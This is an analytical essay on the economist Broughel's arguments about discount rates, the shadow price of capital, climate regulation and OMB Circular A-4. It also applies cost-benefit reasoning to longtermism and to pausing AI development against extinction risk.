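In standard growth models, returns to capital diminish, so displacing a dollar of capital raises the return on the capital that remains. People then invest a little more, and the gap closes over time. The draft's shadow price of 1.2 depends on an equation that assumes this convergence. Newell, Pizer and Prest, in *The Shadow Price of Capital*, derive a central value of 1.1 and a range of 1.1 to 1.2. They applied the method to the government's analysis of the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule on power stations, and found the plan's net benefits far less sensitive to displaced capital than under a 7 percent discount rate.

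Broughel rejected the value of 1.2 because the calculation behind it assumes convergence, uses society's average saving rate instead of the higher rate at which people save an extra dollar, and leaves out the risk premium. Broughel and Baxter conceded that diminishing returns "could imply rather modest costs" from the rule they studied. They chose constant returns as a compromise, because increasing returns would make the costs much larger.

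A compromise between the two cases still gives an infinite cost at a discount rate of 1.7 percent, which settles the question in favour of investment. Mild convergence makes the cost finite. If capital earns 7 percent but the gap left by a displaced dollar closes by 4 percent a year, society loses the return on the missing capital and the consumption that people give up to replace it. These losses total (0.07 + 0.04)/(0.017 + 0.04), or about $1.93 for each dollar displaced. Broughel may therefore be right that 1.2 is too low, which would raise the cost of climate rules but not make their benefits irrelevant.

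Even if returns did not diminish, the capital would have to survive. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, discussing the advice to invest money now instead of cutting emissions, observed that no safe assets last as long as the effects of climate change. An article in the winter 2025–26 issue of *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, repeats the point and calls it doubtful that anyone could create a way to carry wealth securely across centuries. Broughel suggested in 2021 that governments set up sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money, to build up wealth for later generations. That might work for money in the fund. But when a government decides against a climate rule, the money stays with firms and households, who may spend it, and wars or bad policy may destroy what they build.

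### Whether climate damage is only lost consumption

Carbon benefits drop out of the calculation only if they consist entirely of consumption. The climate models use "consumption equivalents" only as a unit for expressing damage. A flood that wrecks a factory destroys capital, and a farmer who loses a harvest has less to invest. Broughel acknowledged this possibility in his 2021 footnote, but the 2023 comment doesn't repeat the caveat.

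Broughel's own method further weakens his conclusion. He and Baxter found that, on the agency's figures, a second pandemic rule, on vaccination and testing, would save money overall by preventing illness. They assumed that people would invest 80 percent of the savings and that this investment would compound at 5.6 percent. To be consistent, an analyst would have to make the same assumption about a climate rule that saves people money by preventing floods or crop failures. Both the costs and the benefits of the rule would then affect investment, and the analyst would have to compare the size and timing of those effects.

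Many climate rules would still do badly in that comparison. If capital grows at 5.6 percent, $100 of financial damage avoided a century from now offsets only about 43 cents of investment displaced today. An agency would have to count such benefits, however small. Cheap ways to cut emissions might pass, especially those that prevent damage soon. The comparison would still exclude deaths and lost species, as Broughel's 2018 method did.

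### The final circular and its reversal

The office also sent its draft to nine outside reviewers, including Pizer and Viscusi, and put the discount rate first on its list of topics. *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4* (Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues, 2023) collects their reports and opens with a review by the economist Joseph Aldy that is far more favorable than Broughel's. Aldy thought the draft generally reflected the state of academic knowledge well. He wanted it shorter, and suggested moving the competing views on discount rates into a separate preamble so that the circular contained only instructions to agencies. Broughel, by contrast, wanted the ethical disagreement stated in the guidance itself.

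Aldy and Broughel were closer on equity weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. Aldy called the draft's proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and preferred a plain table showing who gains and who pays, so that readers could apply their own standard. Broughel asked for separate, unweighted results for different groups.

The office issued the final circular in November 2023 with a social discount rate of 2 percent, up from 1.7 percent. Broughel's argument about carbon still holds at the higher rate if owners reinvest 80 percent of their returns. If they reinvest 20 percent, this small increase halves the shadow price, from about 19 to about 9.5, which shows how unstable the shadow price is when the discount rate is close to the growth rate.

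The circular lasted little more than a year. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. Broughel had asked the office to withdraw the draft, but this was hardly the reform he wanted, because it restored two rates he had criticized. He had called the 3 percent rate "a worst practice" for concealing a value judgment behind market data, and the 7 percent rate "at best, a crude rule of thumb".

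In Executive Order 14154, Trump also told agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations. The Cato Institute article lists earlier official values of $42 a ton under President Obama, $7 or less in Trump's first term and $190 by the end of 2023 under President Biden, and attributes much of the change to the choice of discount rate.

The article reruns GIVE, one of the models behind the $190 figure, to measure how much the social cost of carbon depends on ethics. It keeps the model's science and economic forecasts fixed and changes only pure time preference and aversion to inequality, the two ethical terms in the Ramsey formula. Across values that economists have defended, the estimates range from $39 to $279 a ton. The model's own settings give $183 at a 2 percent near-term discount rate and $78 at 3 percent.

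This is good evidence for Broughel's claim that the rate is an ethical choice. It comes from a group with similar politics, in a magazine that had published him before, but the article also quotes Kenneth Arrow, who called the problem of discounting the far future "largely ethical". The Cato Institute article differs from Broughel on policy, however. It criticises the Trump administration for dismissing the estimates altogether, and asks officials to state and defend their ethical assumptions. Even under the least generous assumptions it tests, a ton of carbon dioxide has a cost of $39. Broughel's argument removes that cost from the efficiency test only if it adds an economic forecast that displaced capital would have kept compounding faster than the discount rate.

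## 2023 to 2026: longtermism, AI risk and the value of technological progress

Broughel's views on discounting place him close to longtermism, the idea that decisions now should give great weight to their effects on the very long-run future. In 2023 he reviewed its best-known statement, *What We Owe the Future* by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, for the economics website Econlib. He called it the clearest and best-argued case yet for caring about future generations. He found its ethics "fairly anodyne", since discriminating against people who live later would be harder to defend.

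Broughel objected to what MacAskill wants people to do. MacAskill is a leader of effective altruism, a movement for evidence-based philanthropy whose charities give much of their money to poor people in developing countries. Broughel argued that "investing most of one's spare income in financial markets" might be more longtermist than buying malaria bed nets, because accumulated wealth raises living standards for everyone who comes later. He cited Arrow's worry about extreme saving and wished MacAskill had been franker about the sacrifices involved.

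At the 5.6 percent growth rate Broughel uses for capital, $1,000 invested today would become about $232,000 in a century. But a child who survives malaria also grows up to work, save and raise children, and Broughel's 2018 example counted the businesses that would not exist if 100 people had died. Investing and saving lives therefore both have returns that compound, and he didn't compare them. He also conceded that much of MacAskill's giving has little to do with longtermism. For a longtermist, the main alternative to an investment fund is work to prevent catastrophes.

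MacAskill fears that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that equal or surpass people at most tasks, could make its designers' values permanent or lead to human extinction. He would delay some dangerous technologies until people can control them, however long that takes. Broughel replied that almost no technology is truly safe, that long delays could seriously harm many generations, and that MacAskill's book might encourage "further complacency and stagnation". He asked whether delaying nuclear weapons would have been right if the Allies had then lost the Second World War.

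MacAskill also regards stagnation as a danger to the long-run future, and devotes a chapter to it. He and Broughel agree that later people count as much as people alive today and that progress matters for those later people, but they disagree about whether holding back a good technology is worse than rushing a dangerous one.

### Wealth as protection

Broughel developed his side of this disagreement in *Rules for Robots* (2023), a paper on AI policy for the Competitive Enterprise Institute. He borrowed a distinction between two ways governments can deal with danger, which the institute's founder, Fred Smith, had used in writing about climate policy in 1997. They can try to prevent a danger through regulation, or they can rely on the resilience that comes from markets and growth. On this view, prevention tends to make society poorer, while resilience makes it richer and better able to deal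 with many kinds of danger.

This is a good argument about unforeseen dangers. A rule against one hazard helps only with that hazard, but a rich country can pay for hospitals, vaccines or sea walls as it needs them. However, wealth can't help anyone after extinction, and Broughel accepted that society may have only one chance to respond correctly to an existential risk.

The same technology may also create both wealth and danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) describes a paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend enough on reducing them. If so, growth might help by shortening this period, provided it doesn't raise the risk faster than people learn to control it.

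Broughel set out eight scenarios for AGI, based on whether it is feasible, how dangerous it is, and whether policy can achieve the desired outcome at high or low cost. He judged resilience better in four scenarios and prevention better in none. In the other four, either might be better. He concluded that resilience should be the default.

Counting scenarios can't establish this, because the scenarios differ in probability and stakes. A small chance of an extinction that policy could prevent might matter more than all the other scenarios together. Resilience comes out ahead in four scenarios, two because AGI is impossible or harmless and two because prevention can't work. The total also depends on how finely the table divides the possibilities. Splitting harmless AGI into two kinds would put resilience ahead in five scenarios out of nine.

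Broughel left open whether even cheap prevention of an existential risk is worthwhile, because it could backfire. A pause might hold back careful developers while rogue states or terrorists carried on. This could happen, but the argument also needs an estimate of how likely it is. But he also wrote that for existential risks "extreme solutions can sometimes make sense", and that restricting access to AI software would be reasonable if it were likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

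### Pascal's mugging

Existential risks also pose a problem for cost-benefit analysis. If extinction would destroy something of enormous value, even a small reduction in its probability seems worth almost any cost. Broughel called this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. In it, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises him a reward so large that even a minute chance of receiving it seems to justify the loss.

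Broughel proposed putting less weight on the cost-benefit total and asking for evidence that the danger exists and that the proposed policy would reduce it. He allowed that heavy spending may be legitimate if there is such evidence. This test is sensible for a stranger's promise but hard to apply to an event that can happen only once. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) treats both Pascal's mugging and the measurement of risks that have never materialised as problems for economists to address, and suggests more public funding for AI safety research.

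Broughel's argument about carbon has the same structure as Pascal's mugging. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that displaced capital would have compounded forever at 5.6 percent, the expected cost of displacing it would still be infinite. Anyone who distrusts multiplying huge values by tiny probabilities has reason to distrust both arguments.

### One-time gains, delays and lasting changes in growth

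The loss from caution depends on what it delays. Broughel had set out the main cases in *Regulation and Economic Growth* (2017), a book based on his doctoral thesis. His thesis supervisor, writing on the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), admitted to bias but called it the best piece written on how regulation affects growth.

The book starts from the Solow model, in which output depends on capital, labour and technology, and returns to capital diminish. A higher saving rate therefore makes people permanently richer, but their incomes eventually return to their old growth rate. Only a lasting increase in the pace of technological progress can raise that rate permanently.

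A new technology may raise output once without changing its long-run growth rate. If a regulator delays that technology by ten years, people lose the gain for those years, but long-run output is the same. A technology that permanently raises the growth rate opens a gap that widens every year. In Broughel's example, $100 of income grows to $164 after fifty years at 1 percent and to $438 at 3 percent. Any delay to such a technology leaves output lower in every later year. Under a permanent ban, people never get the gain from either kind of technology.

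Broughel used these distinctions to judge the precautionary principle, which tells governments to hold back new technologies until developers show they are safe. He wrote that the principle deserves to be taken seriously "but along a continuum". A short delay is reasonable for a technology with few uses and a large downside. It is much less reasonable for a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, which spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions.

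The book also gives a reason to doubt that AI will raise growth permanently. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Broughel concluded that even most general-purpose technologies probably don't raise the growth rate for good. On this evidence, a temporary delay to AI would do far less harm than his warnings about stagnation imply. But growth may have stayed at 2 percent only because new technologies kept arriving. AI might also break the pattern, as Jones notes, if machines begin to produce new ideas themselves.

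There is better evidence that some kinds of regulation slow growth. In *The impact of economic regulation on growth*, Broughel and Hahn (2022) surveyed comparisons between countries and found an apparent consensus that rules restricting entry to markets are generally harmful. This supports Broughel's objection to licences for AI developers, but it can't show whether a particular licence would prevent a catastrophe.

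### What a pause would cost

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month pause in AI research. Broughel dismissed the idea as a misguided use of the precautionary principle. The calculation below tests that judgment with his 2018 welfare function, which adds up consumption without discounting. The calculation is not his, and it treats extinction only as the loss of all later consumption.

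Suppose consumption would grow by 2 percent a year forever. If all growth stopped for one year and then resumed, consumption in every later year would be about 2 percent lower. Let p be the chance that humanity survives advanced AI without the pause, and q the chance with it. Over a long horizon, expected consumption is proportional to p without the pause and to q/1.02 with it. The pause therefore raises expected consumption if q is more than 1.02 times p. If the chance of survival without the pause were 90 percent, the pause would have to raise it above 91.8 percent.

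A five-year halt would lower later consumption by 9.4 percent. To make up for that, the chance of survival would have to rise by 10.4 percent of its level, from 90 to 99.4 percent. If the initial risk of extinction was below 9.4 percent, the halt could not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. For a one-year halt, that threshold is about 2 percent.

These are demanding thresholds, but they assume that a pause in AI stops every kind of growth. Other assumptions give very different results:

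| What the pause does | Rise in the chance of survival needed, one year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all growth, which then continues at 2 percent for ever | 2 percent of its level | 10.4 percent |
| Stops all growth, which later levels off after 200 years of growth in all, in a future of 10,000 years | 0.01 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Delays a one-time gain from AI | Close to zero | Close to zero |
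| Delays a lasting rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| Delays a lasting rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent | 7.8 percent | 46 percent |
| Slows growth for good | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |

If growth levels off, a pause only postpones when people reach the highest level of consumption. They lose a few years at that level out of thousands, so even a tiny improvement in the chance of survival is worth more. Broughel explains in his book that delaying a one-time gain also causes little loss, for a similar reason. If growth stayed at 10 percent forever, a pause would cause an extremely large loss, but it is hard to believe that consumption could grow so fast without limit.

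A pause that permanently slowed growth, even slightly, would always be worse as measured by the undiscounted sum of expected consumption. Suppose it raised the chance of survival from 80 to 90 percent but lowered growth from 2 to 1.9 percent. Expected consumption would be higher for about the first 120 years and lower in every year after that, and over an infinite future the later losses would outweigh the earlier gains.

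### Extinction and the returns to capital

At a zero discount rate, Broughel's cost of displaced investment is infinite because of the future returns to capital. Extinction would also end those returns, on all past investment, so preventing it has infinite value too. The cost and the benefit are then both infinite, whereas in his carbon argument the benefit was finite.

The costs and benefits of a safety rule can be compared as shares of the future. If consumption is proportional to capital, a rule that displaces a thousandth of the world's capital breaks even when it raises the chance of survival by about a thousandth of its current level. This fits the exception Broughel made for catastrophic risks in 2021.

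A constant risk of extinction also acts like a discount rate. If capital compounds at 5.6 percent a year and the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent, the expected consumption from that capital grows at only about 4.5 percent. Permanently removing the risk would raise this growth rate. In his book, Broughel treats lasting changes in growth rates as the most important ones for later generations.

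### How much risk faster growth is worth

So far an extra dollar has counted the same however rich people are. In *The AI Dilemma*, a working paper that he published in 2024, the Stanford economist Jones allowed its value to fall as consumption rises. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. He calls the risk figures "completely made up", since he uses them to show what the answer depends on.

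Society should keep using the AI until

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left side is now roughly 6. The right side is 10/1 = 10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises. How fast it rises depends on η, which measures aversion to inequality in the Ramsey formula and also measures aversion to risk in this model. The table gives Jones's results for η of 1, 2 and 3. The other two rows apply his model to Broughel's value of zero and to 1.35, the average in the expert survey by Drupp and colleagues.

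| η | Years of using the AI | Consumption afterwards | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit | Approaches 100 percent |
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 1.35 | 10.6 | 2.9 times | 10 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 percent |

With an η of zero, expected consumption keeps rising because the 10 percent growth always outweighs the 1 percent risk. Under the model, society should therefore use the AI forever, even though extinction becomes almost certain. Few people would accept this conclusion, which is a stronger objection to linear utility than any of the examples about regulation. The results are also sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side of the equation is only 5, and Jones finds that society should stop at once when η is 1, 2 or 3.

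Jones's value of life also lowers the gain in survival needed to justify a pause. If a year of life were always worth six times a year's consumption, a one-year halt to all growth would need to raise the chance of survival by only about 0.3 percent in relative terms, instead of 2 percent. A five-year halt would need to raise it by about 1.7 percent. Counting extinction only as lost consumption therefore makes a pause look much worse than it would under the valuations of life that Broughel uses elsewhere.

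In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. Even if the AI immediately made consumption infinite, the acceptable risk would be only 7 percent at an η of 2 and 2.6 percent at an η of 3, because there is a limit to how much consumption can add to well-being. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would be about 30 percent at an η of 2, because longer lives and a lower risk of extinction both add years of life.

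A commitment to future people does not by itself determine whether to hurry or wait on AI, because a lower discount rate can favour either. When η is above 1 and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because more of the future is at stake. But if AI halves death rates, discounting the future less can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent. With Broughel's η of zero, a low rate also favours speed, provided that AI raises growth permanently.

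Broughel would probably object to the whole framework. The Competitive Enterprise Institute has posted an undated extract from a Forbes column, *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, which says that the Ramsey approach "stands on shaky scientific ground". Broughel probably wrote the column. Jones does rely on a social planner of the kind Broughel rejects, but judging AI by undiscounted consumption would also be a value judgment.

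Jones leaves out the possibility that safety research could lower the risk while people wait. He notes that if it did, it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling. Lowering the risk is the main purpose of a pause, so whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much safer each year of waiting makes AI, as well as on how much growth is lost.

### Prevention without longtermism

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued for catastrophe prevention without giving any weight to the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on what living citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death, already justifies spending much more on prevention than governments now do. They thought longtermists should campaign for policies that pass this test, because voters would not accept the sacrifices that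 a purely longtermist government would demand.

The United States has about 340 million people, so a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all would save 340,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, the figure behind Jones's estimate, those lives are worth $3.4 trillion. Even Posner, who wanted agencies to leave distant generations out of their calculations, could accept this reasoning.

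Counting only people alive today also removes much of Broughel's worry about Pascal's mugging, because it limits the possible benefit. A one-in-a-million reduction in the risk is then worth $3.4 billion, not an unlimited amount. His method of weighing lives lost against lives saved would not obviously change the conclusion. He estimates that one person dies for every $74.5 million of lost income, which implies that a $1 trillion programme would cause about 13,400 deaths at first. More deaths would follow if the lost investment compounded, but only if humanity survived. The weakest part of the case is the assumption that a programme would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and Broughel is right to ask for evidence of that.
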